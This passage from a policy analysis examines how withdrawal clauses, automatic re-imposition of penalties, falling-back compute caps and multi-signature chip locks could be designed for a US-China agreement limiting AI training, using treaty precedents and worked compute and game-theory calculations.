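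Long notice periods may not deter states from signing. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because long notice also delays everyone else's departure. States were also more likely to sign if they had accepted the same type of clause before, which is a practical reason to copy familiar wording. The evidence is only suggestive for AI, because few agreements in the data had long notice periods, and waiting a year to leave a fishing or pollution treaty harms a state much less than waiting a year while a rival trains a stronger model.

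### How the Paris Agreement outlasted a government

The Paris Agreement combines a waiting period with a notice period. No member could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, and leaving then took another year. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) describes the United States' exit. Trump announced it on 1 June 2017, and because his government followed the procedure, it took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. President Biden rejoined as soon as he took office, so the United States was out for only 107 days.

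Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit clause largely cancelled the effect of the withdrawal. This is truer of US membership than of US conduct. Trump announced that the United States would stop carrying out the agreement's non-binding parts that same day, including its target for cutting emissions. The four-year procedure kept a place in the agreement open for the next president but required little of Trump.

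The timing was also lucky, because the Paris Agreement had entered into force four days before the 2016 election. The three-year wait and one-year notice period together covered almost exactly one presidential term. If the JCPOA had used the same periods from its Adoption Day in October 2015, Trump could have completed his exit by October 2019, with 15 months left in office. When he moved to leave the Paris Agreement again in 2025, the three-year wait had long since ended, so he could give notice a week into his second term, and the US was out a year later. A one-time waiting period protects an agreement only from the first hostile government.

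A notice period would have to last four years to outlast any American president's term. No AI developer could plan around that, and it wouldn't help with China, where no election is due to replace the leader. Huikuri and Shim's study of 2,536 investment treaties suggests how the two countries might bargain. Democracies that export capital want easy exits for themselves, because voters may change policy, but they accept longer commitments when the partner is an autocracy whose promises they trust less. The United States might likewise want to hold China to an AI agreement for years while keeping a quick exit for itself. An ordinary exit clause applies equally to both countries, so the United States would have to choose between binding China for years and being able to leave quickly.

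A state can also leave the Paris Agreement by leaving its parent treaty, the 1992 UN climate convention, because Article 28 treats withdrawal from the convention as withdrawal from both. The convention's waiting period for withdrawal had expired for the United States in the 1990s, so Trump could have given one year's notice in 2017 and been out of both by the summer of 2018. An AI agreement built on an earlier framework treaty would need to close this route.

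### Two exit clauses for AI

Both of the detailed AI proposals use the "extraordinary events" formula, but their exit terms have nearly opposite purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop a state that leaves from building dangerous AI, while Finke wants a member to be able to leave in time to keep up with a rival outside the agreement.

| Term | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
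| Duties before leaving | Remove or disable all large groups of AI chips and chip-making equipment | None specified |
| Position after leaving | Still open to sanctions, sabotage or attack if it pursues superintelligence | Free of the cap |
| Response to a rival outside the agreement | Members stop it, by force if necessary | Members may leave and compete |

Article XV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to spend the 12 months before it leaves helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run AI systems above the agreement's limits. It must move every large group of chips to a place that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make the chips permanently unusable. After it leaves, the other members may still take "Protective Actions" against it, which range from cyber operations to military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues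 acknowledge that requiring a state to give up equipment goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

The year of notice benefits the remaining members as long as the departing state obeys the limits throughout. But a state with 100,000 H200-class chips could fit twelve 29-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP into the notice period if it stopped obeying. Only inspection can prevent that. Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could announce its departure and then block an inspection of its own sites. The drafters should suspend a departing member's vote on matters that concern it.

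A larger difficulty is that lawful exit would be so costly. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, 100,000 of them cost about $3.1 billion, and a leading AI power has far more than that. A state that stays in the agreement can use its chips to run permitted models, while a state that leaves lawfully loses them all. Nobody who wanted to train a larger model would choose that route. A state will prefer lawful exit to secret breach only if

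cost of lawful exit < chance that others detect a breach × cost of the penalty

If the penalty for cheating is 100 and the chance of detection is 60 percent, lawful exit must impose a burden of less than 60 to be the better choice. Under Article XV, a departing state that cooperates gives up its chips and gains mainly a lower risk of attack. The clause is therefore almost a ban on leaving, which is probably what its drafters want, since they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. They should expect a government that changes its mind to cheat or openly defy the agreement.

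Finke derives his four-month notice period from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a member that gives notice when building starts would be free of the cap by the time its rival is ready. He notes that four months is shorter than most treaties require, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements for which Koremenos and Nau give notice periods.

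The calculation assumes that the member sees the construction begin. If it takes two months to notice, the rival has a two-month head start. Under a 12-month notice period the head start would be ten months, which supports Finke's case for keeping notice short. But his figure is cautious, because he also reports that the fastest plan for a much larger, gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months. Against that rival, a member that noticed after two months and gave four months' notice would be free six months before the rival finished. Good monitoring of chip sales would give even earlier warning, so the parties could lengthen the notice period as their monitoring improved.

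Four months' notice protects the remaining members much less. If China gives notice and the United States takes a month to decide to follow, China will be free of the cap for a month before the United States is, which is long enough for the 29-day run. The drafters could remove this gap by letting any other member leave on the same date as the first, as long as it gives notice before that date.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and guns of warships from 1922, and to the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties. The naval treaty is an awkward example because it had an exit. A member could end it at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave that notice in December 1934. Japanese engineers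 spent the notice period designing the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. The case supports a long guaranteed term more than the absence of an exit, and it also shows that a state can use a notice period to prepare.

Without an exit clause, a state that wanted to leave would probably claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal on this ground only if the change was unforeseen and transforms the state's remaining obligations. Finke thinks an outsider close to overtaking the members might qualify. But if the drafters had discussed this danger, the other members could answer that it was foreseen. The members would then be arguing over what a general rule of law means when they most needed a clear procedure.

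### Who would make a great power surrender its chips?

The United States and China acting together could probably force a small state to give up its chips. They could refuse to sell it new ones, cut off its trade and threaten its data centres. If one of them were leaving the agreement, only the other could apply comparable pressure, and both have nuclear weapons. A threat by either to bomb the other's data centres would be hard to believe and dangerous to carry out.

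Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent for action against a state that has left a treaty. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, three years after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They admit that the sanctions did not stop the programme. The precedent is even weaker against the two leading AI powers, because each can veto any sanctions the Council proposes.

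States have given up valuable equipment, but usually when entering an agreement, in exchange for something they wanted. Iran shipped out its uranium before it received sanctions relief. Once a government has decided to leave, the other parties have little left to offer it, so they would do better to obtain physical control at the start. Scher and colleagues mention placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement, and fitting chips with remote locks. A government might refuse such terms, but the others would then find out before accepting limits themselves.

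The parties could also require less of a departing state, letting it keep the chips it already owned and surrender only those it had received under the agreement. It would lose what the others had given it in return for cooperating, but not its whole computing industry. These terms would not prevent it from training a dangerous model, but they might make a government willing to leave lawfully, which would give the others months of warning that they would not get from a secret breach.

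### A drafter's checklist

1. Form. A binding treaty is worth having if the votes exist. If they do not, the United States can also join through an ordinary act of Congress, which needs a majority in each house and gives both a stake in the result. Each party should declare when it joins which body must approve its exit, and a notice should count only if that body has approved it. A president could still defy the rule, but other governments could then treat the notice as invalid.

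2. Notice. The period should be longer than the others need to confirm the departure and respond, and inspections should continue until the last day. If the departing state must hand over equipment, it should do so in stages, such as a quarter every three months, so that a refusal comes to light early. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect, so the text should make any later notice start from zero. North Korea gave 90 days' notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended it after 89. When it left in 2003, it claimed that it had only one day still to serve.

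3. Duties that survive exit. Leaving normally frees a state from future obligations, but Helfer (2010), in *Exiting Custom*, notes that it remains responsible for violations committed before its exit took effect. Inspectors will need access to computing records from the period of membership to find such violations, so that access should continue for a year or two. A former member should also have to protect any secrets it learned through inspections. Investment treaties go much further. According to Huikuri and Shim, the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. An AI agreement could protect contracts for chips or hosted models in a similar way for a shorter time, so that customers did not lose everything when a government changed.

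4. Return of benefits. The JCPOA had no rule on this. After 2018 Iran kept the money it had already received, and the other parties kept the advantage of the uranium it had shipped abroad. An AI agreement should list what each side must return, replace or disable, and name someone outside both governments to hold part of it from the beginning. The list should leave out knowledge and published model weights.

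5. Terms of re-entry. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement 30 days after Biden sent in the paperwork, with no conditions. That was sensible for a climate treaty, which gains from every returning member. Under an AI agreement, a state that left for the same 107 days could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and come back with the models. It should have to declare everything it trained while it was out, and keep any model above the cap out of use until the other members agree to its release.

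## Designing automatic re-imposition for AI limits

Snapback could restore the UN sanctions on Iran because the old resolutions were available to revive and Iran had no way to block the notification. Inspectors had also published figures on Iran's uranium, and UN staff were willing to put the sanctions list back online. An automatic clause for AI would need a counterpart to each of these four conditions. The main difficulty is that the United States and China would have the most to limit and would be the only states able to put much pressure on each other.

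### What an automatic clause needs

The Security Council has never imposed measures over AI, so it has none to restore. The Council could adopt penalties and suspend them in the same resolution, but the United States and China would each have to refrain from vetoing penalties aimed partly at itself. National measures are more realistic. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and China restricts exports of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Each government can suspend its own rules and later restore them.

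A government can suspend export controls only if its law allows. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, to China to the annual defence bill. The ban would last at least 18 months. Unless the final law includes a waiver, the president could not offer China those chips during that time, whatever limits China accepted in return.

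The accused party must also be unable to block the trigger, a requirement that older arms control bodies met poorly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the commissions that handled disputes under the START nuclear treaties. These commissions decided by consensus, so neither Washington nor Moscow could obtain a ruling that the other opposed.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness. Its Executive Council decides by consensus, so it could not find that the United States or China had broken the treaty without that country's own vote. The accused country cannot, however, veto the "Protective Actions" that any party may take on credible evidence. Except in emergencies, a party should first try milder steps such as sanctions. The draft does not prepare any of these steps in advance, but an automatic clause could.

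Evidence of a breach would be stronger at declared data centres than at hidden ones. At declared sites, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP started, so an unapproved run would be a clear breach. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

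Finally, someone has to enforce the re-imposed limits. Russia and China have kept the UN's Iran sanctions committee without experts, so an AI clause should not depend on appointments that the accused party can delay. It could rely on officials who apply their own country's export laws, on inspectors already inside the data centres, or on controls built into the chips.

### How much a violator could train before the deadline

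The time a forbidden run takes depends mostly on the number of chips:

training time = training compute ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved)

A developer running 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent use gets 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. The table applies this rate to the thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues and to a much larger run.

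| Size of run | Status under the draft | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Needs approval above this size | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Upper limit for further training of an existing model | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Upper limit for a new model | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Forbidden | 29 days | 8 years |

Under the draft's dispute rules, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. The next table shows how much computing 100,000 chips could do in that time if the violation began on the day of the complaint, though a real violator would probably have started earlier.

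| Stage | Time since the complaint | Compute completed |
|---|---|---|
| The accused acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The accused explains itself | 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Inspectors enter, if the Council agrees at once | 6 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| A 30-day procedure like the Security Council's ends | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The full JCPOA procedure ends | 65 days | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

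The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state ten days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues propose five, and say even that may be too long. It is too long if the state has 100,000 chips, because it could do 17 times the permitted amount of computing before its explanation was due. A 30-day procedure would end about a day after a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on those chips, if both started at the same time.

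Shorter deadlines cannot solve this, because no government can establish the facts in seven hours. Reducing the number of chips a violator can use would help much more. On 1,000 hidden chips, a 10²⁴ FLOP run takes 29 days. If someone complained on the first day, inspectors could enter on the sixth, 23 days before the run finished. The draft's chip registers and monitored data centres therefore do more to make snapback possible than its dispute deadlines.

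The parties could also freeze the disputed work while they argue. After a complaint, the accused would stop the suspect run, save it, and let inspectors confirm that the chips were idle. The draft includes parts of this rule. Its technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows worrying abilities in a model, and a state that discovers a forbidden run on its own territory must halt it. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could cancel a pause in its own run. A freeze would work better if a complaint started it automatically and it ended on a fixed date unless inspectors found a violation.

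A single mistaken freeze would be fairly cheap. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, idling 100,000 of them for six days costs about $29 million. But the draft permits up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, and if each one triggered a six-day freeze, a rival could idle the same data centre for a third of the year. The parties could discourage this by making the accuser idle as many of its own chips for as long. A freeze would not help with a secret site until inspectors found it, because nobody could check that the chips had stopped.

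### Suspending national measures: the trade truce

The simplest design uses trade rules that each government already controls. The United States and China have had a similar arrangement since November 2025, although it does not limit AI development.

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on listed companies to any business they owned at least half of, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). On 9 October China greatly widened its controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and both governments suspended their new rules for a year.

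The two governments described the exchange differently. In a statement quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, China's commerce ministry promised to suspend the October controls for a year and to "study and refine specific plans". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) also announced general licences for several minerals, which the White House called the "de facto removal" of controls dating from 2023. If one government expected removal and the other thought it had promised only a pause, the first could later complain of a breach.

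The truce works like snapback, except that a date triggers it. The suspended rules return on the last day unless both sides extend the suspension, so neither has to prove a violation or win a vote to restore them. This resembles the six-month renewals that Zarif says Iran refused in 2015, but under the truce each side can lose something.

The first year was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Each government then had to extend its own measures one at a time, and the dates no longer match exactly.

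| Suspended measure | Government | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Export controls on 16 American entities | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Part of the controls on dual-use goods sold to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

The American date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and the rare-earth date from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The other two dates come from Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen did not change tariffs,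 according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). If neither government acts, the American rule will return on 10 January, and China's suspension of some export controls on dual-use goods will end 17 days later.

Each side has complained about the other's conduct. Bessent said in September that China was buying the promised 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products. The White House said the same month that the two governments were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", the Associated Press reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the tighter November rule on renting computing power abroad as closing a loophole in existing controls. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had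 agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The American promises listed by the White House covered tariffs, shipping measures and the Affiliates Rule, but not controls on chips. The new rule therefore broke none of the listed promises, though it took away access that Chinese companies valued. An AI agreement would need a standstill clause, which bars a party from introducing a new rule that has the same effect as a suspended one. A week after its threat, China extended its suspension on dual-use goods instead of letting the whole truce lapse.

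An AI version could work as follows.

1. The United States suspends listed chip controls and China suspends listed mineral controls. Both accept the same cap on training compute.
2. The suspensions last a year and end unless both governments renew them.
3. If one government believes the other has broken the cap, it gives notice. The accused has five days to answer, and the accuser's controls return on the tenth day unless it withdraws the notice.
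4. The accused may restore its own listed controls in reply, but the compute cap continues to bind both.

This design needs no new institution, and the accused cannot veto it. But restored export controls would act too slowly to stop a violation. Suppose China holds 100,000 advanced chips, buys another 10,000 a month and secretly starts a 29-day training run. If the United States complains on the first day and restores its controls on the tenth, China loses about 6,000 chips that would have arrived during the run, but it can still finish on time with the chips it already has.

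The threat of losing future chips might deter a run, but it would deter less as China's own chips improved. Very short renewal periods, like the present two months, also weaken the bargain because a company cannot plan a data centre around chips it may be unable to buy when the building is ready.

### A compute cap that falls back

The second design restores the limit on AI directly. Suppose the parties start with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and raise it to 10²⁵ for a year. At the end of the year, the cap returns to 10²⁴ unless the United States and China both vote to keep the higher level. If either country reports a breach before then, the vote is moved up to within ten days of the report. Either country can therefore restore the lower cap by voting against the higher one, even if the other objects.

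Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Suppose the official lowered the cap to 10²³ because of a new training method. The country that discovered the method could restore the old cap within a month by withholding its approval. An agreement could instead keep the lower cap in force until both countries agreed to raise it, but it would then have to limit how far one official could lower the cap, perhaps to a tenth of the agreed level.

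Unlike Iran's accusers, a government that brought back the lower cap would also restrict its own developers. This should discourage false accusations, but less when the accuser is ahead. For example, an American developer might complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in March, which would take about three days on 100,000 chips. If the United States then let the cap fall in April, a Chinese developer planning the same run for May could not catch up.

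If one side has already trained a model under the higher cap, the other could be allowed to complete a matching run before the cap falls, but this would add a second powerful model just when the parties had stopped trusting each other. It would be safer to treat models trained under the higher cap as provisional. Developers would keep them in inspected data centres without publishing their weights, and would take them out of service if the cap fell. Inspectors could see that the models were out of service but could not rule out a hidden copy.

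Developers would also hurry to use the higher cap before it ended. If the vote were due on 31 December, a developer with 100,000 chips could start a 10²⁵ FLOP run on 28 December and finish in time. The parties could refuse to approve any run in the month before the vote.

On-site inspectors could apply a lower cap at once by declining to approve larger runs, but a government could expel them. Wasil and colleagues record that when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, both it and the United States said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Without inspections, however, neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so. An agreement that automatically restores a lower cap therefore needs a further penalty, such as the return of trade controls, for a state that expels inspectors or ignores the new limit.

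### Chips that need several signatures

In the third design, the chips themselves would stop a forbidden run, and several governments would control the mechanism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the basic method, called offline licensing.

1. The manufacturer builds a lock into each chip that recognises the digital signatures of the chosen authorities.
2. The authorities sign a licence that allows the chip a certain number of operations, or a certain period of use.
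3. The chip checks the signatures and counts its own operations, without needing an internet connection.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply until its owner loads a new one.

An order to stop would be less reliable because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains, the owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block the order. The owner cannot forge a signature, however, so the authorities can stop the chip by not issuing one. The drafters of UN snapback used the same approach when they had the Council vote on continuing sanctions relief rather than on restoring sanctions.

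The number of required signatures determines who has the power. The table assumes that there are three signatories (the United States, China and a neutral body) and that each independently misses 1 percent of weekly renewals because of a technical fault or delay.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips | Accidental stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one signatory | About 1.5 a year |
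| Any two | Any two signatories together | About one in 65 years |
| Any one | Only all three together | Practically never |

If the chips need all three signatures to renew their licences, the accused country cannot block a shutdown, but a single broken computer can cause one. If they need only one, the accused can avoid a shutdown by signing its own renewals. If they need any two, the neutral body decides whenever the United States and China disagree. This rule protects best against accidents and abuse, but both countries would find it hard to accept a decision-maker they did not control.

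The length of the licence also limits how large a training run a violator could finish before it expires. About 100,000 chips can complete 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one day. With a weekly licence, a violator could complete at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the last renewal, which is too little for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but enough for one of 10²⁴. To stop the smaller run, the authorities would have to renew the licences more often than every seven hours, even though most of the chips might be serving ordinary customers.

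Requiring signatures only for large-scale training would be more practical. Today's training methods need much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes limiting those connections so that users can't join the chips into a large cluster. A lock could keep the connections slow by default and speed them up only for a training run that the authorities had signed. The chips could then run existing models without a renewal. Developers might eventually find training methods that work over slow connections, so the parties would have to review the limit.

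Nobody could rely on this design yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, found no prototype of multi-party control. It lists open questions, including how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, and who chooses the signatories. Cloud companies already use chips that can prove what software is running on them, but those chips would not withstand tampering by a government that had them in its own laboratory.

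*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger lock made of thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip, each of which would check for permission separately. The blocks would have to be built into future chips. Petrie thinks a version in firmware, the basic software built into a device, would be the quickest to introduce but much less secure. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that locks able to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. They think manufacturers might then need another one to two years to produce new chips or refit old ones, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

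The American debate has not got that far, and Congress is still considering whether to require chips that can verify their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called this "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing. A multi-party lock is a much harder problem than location tracking, because the chip's owner may be a government determined to break the lock.

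### The danger of a remote off-switch

The most serious objection to licensed chips is that whoever controls the licences could use them as a weapon. A government that can stop a forbidden training run by withholding its signature could also shut down the AI services that a rival's banks, hospitals or armed forces depend on. It could do this in the first hour of a war, or threaten it in a tariff dispute. Someone who stole the signing keys, or a hacker who blocked renewals, might have the same power without any government's consent. According to *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026), authority over licensed chips rests with whoever controls the key that signs the licences, whatever the formal rules are.

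In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Chinese officials would be even less likely to welcome an American-designed chip with an openly declared off-switch. The United States would also have no reason to trust a lock that Huawei had built into Chinese chips unless American engineers could examine the design.

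One argument for refusing licences is that the other ways of stopping a major power are worse. Scher and colleagues would allow military strikes on data centres as a last resort. Refusing a licence kills nobody and destroys nothing, and the authorities can reverse it in minutes. But because the step is so mild, a government that would never bomb a data centre might well use it to win a trade dispute.

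This objection seems decisive against a lock that can stop all use of a chip. No major power is likely to give a rival the power to shut down its economy, and an agreement that gave both sides this power could make a crisis more dangerous, since each would fear that the other would use it first. The objection is much weaker against a lock that only prevents large training runs. If one government abused that lock, the other would lose time on its next model, but its hospitals and banks could keep using the models they had.

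The way the parties write the rule would also matter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* distinguishes a rule that applies equally to every device from a licence that an authority can refuse to a particular owner. A uniform rule makes it harder for the parties to single anyone out. They could set every chip not to join a run above 10²⁵ FLOP until both governments approved a higher limit for everyone. They could not then punish one violator through its chips, but they could use trade controls instead. They could also take turns fitting the locks, each converting a tenth of its chips at a time, so that neither was ever much more exposed than the other.

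Governments would want to exempt military computers, and a large exemption would leave enough unlocked chips for a forbidden training run. The parties would have to count the exempt chips and keep the number small.

### False alarms, small breaches and a remedy for both sides

Automatic penalties are dangerous when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose 1 percent of data centres break the rules in a given year, and a system that monitors power use and network traffic flags 90 percent of the violators but also 5 percent of the compliant sites. Among 10,000 data centres, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15 percent of its alarms would be real. If inspectors with the same error rates then checked each flagged site independently, a second positive result would raise the chance of a real violation to about 77 percent.

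Even if an alarm had a 77 percent chance of being correct, almost one accusation in four would be mistaken. An alarm should therefore lead to a freeze and an inspection, and trade penalties should wait for the inspectors' findings. The parties might ask for more evidence before restoring all trade controls than before restoring one.

A compute limit is clearer than the JCPOA's undefined "significant non-performance". The draft by Scher and colleagues also assumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove intent. But this treats a university team that miscounts its operations and ends 5 percent over the limit like a secret government project, and the penalties should distinguish between the two.

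The draft allows for several responses, from extra monitoring to the surrender of chips, but the Executive Council would have to agree on each one. Trade controls are easier to re-impose in part. China, for example, could restore its measures against one of 16 American entities and keep them suspended for the rest. A graded scale might look like this.

| Breach | First response | If the breach continues |
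|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete chip register | Extra inspections | The next chip delivery waits |
| Unapproved run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Freeze on the run | Controls return for the company involved |
| Run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Freeze on the run; inspectors seal the known copies of the model | All listed trade controls return |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | Freeze on all large training in the country | All listed trade controls return; no new training licences |

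A party that alleges a breach should be able to start each of the first responses on its own. The JCPOA's participants had to choose between ignoring a minor breach and risking the whole agreement. Small penalties would give the accusing party another option.

Both sides also need a way to respond to a breach without exceeding their own limits, which Iran lacked. An AI agreement could let them answer trade breaches with trade measures. If the United States stopped delivering promised chips, China could restore its mineral controls but would still have to observe the compute cap. The parties should agree in advance on which measures match which breaches. Dollar value would be a poor guide, because a small shipment of rare earths can hold up a factory whose output is worth far more.

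Keeping the cap in force while chip deliveries are stopped gives the parties time to repair the exchange before anyone trains a larger model. But a state that receives none of the chips it bargained for will eventually question why it should keep to the cap, so the agreement should set a deadline for restoring deliveries.

Restored penalties need a way to end as well. Trade controls could lapse after 90 days unless a panel of outside experts confirms the breach. The 90-day count would pause while the accused keeps inspectors out. If the panel finds the accusation false, the accuser would deliver the delayed chips or minerals and compensate the companies that had to wait. The parties should name the experts and their replacements when they sign, so that neither can later protect itself by leaving the panel empty.

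## What the withdrawal of one major AI developer would do

Automatic penalties can influence a party that wants to stay in an agreement, but not one that has decided to leave. If the United States or China left an AI treaty, the other would have to decide within weeks whether to follow. If a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic abandoned a commitment it shared with its rivals, the rivals would face a similar choice, but a government could make the commitment compulsory for all the companies.

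### When staying is worth the risk

Suppose a state gains c by staying in the agreement if every other major member stays, and loses s by staying if another leaves and gets ahead. If the state leaves, it gets r whatever the others do. With p as the chance that the others stay, the state should stay only if

p × c − (1 − p) × s > r, or p > (r + s) ÷ (c + s)

With c = 10, s = 20 and r = 2, p must exceed 22/30, or about 0.73. A government that sees a 70 percent chance of its rival staying should therefore leave, even though both would do better if both stayed. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how suspicion alone could end an agreement. If Beijing thinks Washington is losing confidence, Beijing lowers its own estimate of p, which gives Washington more reason to lose confidence.

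| Terms of the agreement | c | s | r | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Early warning of an exit | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Penalties for leaving | 10 | 20 | −3 | 0.57 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | −3 | 0.13 |

Early warning lowers s, because a state that learns of an exit in time can prepare for it. Inspections give such warning, and so does a notice period if the departing state keeps to the limits until the period ends. Inspections also raise p, because each side can see that the other is complying. Penalties lower r and can make it negative.

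The formula leaves out the advantage of leaving first. If a state gains an extra h by leaving while its rival is still under the cap, staying is the better choice only if p exceeds (r + s) ÷ (c + s − h). With h = 5, the starting threshold rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Once h passes 8, the state should leave even if its rival is certain to stay. A rule that lets other members leave on the same date as the first would bring h close to zero.

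More members make the condition harder to meet. If five other states each independently have a 95 percent chance of staying, the chance that all five stay is 77 percent. With ten states it is 60 percent, below the starting threshold. But an exit should count only if it would put the remaining members behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. During that time, the two could tolerate almost any other member's departure.

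Major AI developers could not easily tolerate each other's withdrawal. Once one developer has announced a definite exit, the probability that it stays, p, is zero. In the starting case, the other developer would then get −20 by staying and 2 by leaving. Even with early warning and penalties, it would get −5 by staying and −3 by leaving. Good terms can make a first exit less likely, but in this model they do not prevent a second.

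### Two exits, month by month

The United States is ahead of China in models and further ahead in hardware. Finke puts the gap in models at about seven months. Scher and colleagues think if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site had about 7 percent of the American one's computing capacity. Comparing two sites does not measure the gap between the countries as a whole, and Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad, which may help explain why their models are only months behind.

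The timetable below is a calculation, not a forecast. It assumes a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and four months' notice, during which both countries comply. The country that does not withdraw first takes a month to give its own notice. The main American site trains on 100,000 H200-class chips, and the main Chinese site on the equivalent of 7,000. Each country then trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 29 days at the American site and nearly 14 months at the Chinese one, or 83 days if China can join five such sites without losing efficiency.

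| Months after the first notice | If the United States leaves | If China leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | American developers start planning the run | Chinese developers start planning the run |
| 1 | China gives notice and restores its mineral controls | The United States gives notice and restores its chip controls |
| 4 | The American run starts | The Chinese run starts |
| 5 | The American run is finished; the Chinese run starts | The American run starts |
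| 6 | A second American run is finished | The American run is finished |
| 7 | China is still training | China has finished, if it joined five sites |
| 8 | China has finished, if it joined five sites | American developers are training further models |
| 12 | A gigawatt-scale data centre begun at month 0 could open | A gigawatt-scale data centre begun at month 0 could open |
| 18 | China is still training, if it used one site | China has finished, if it used one site |
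| 19 | China has finished, if it used one site | Both countries are free of the cap |

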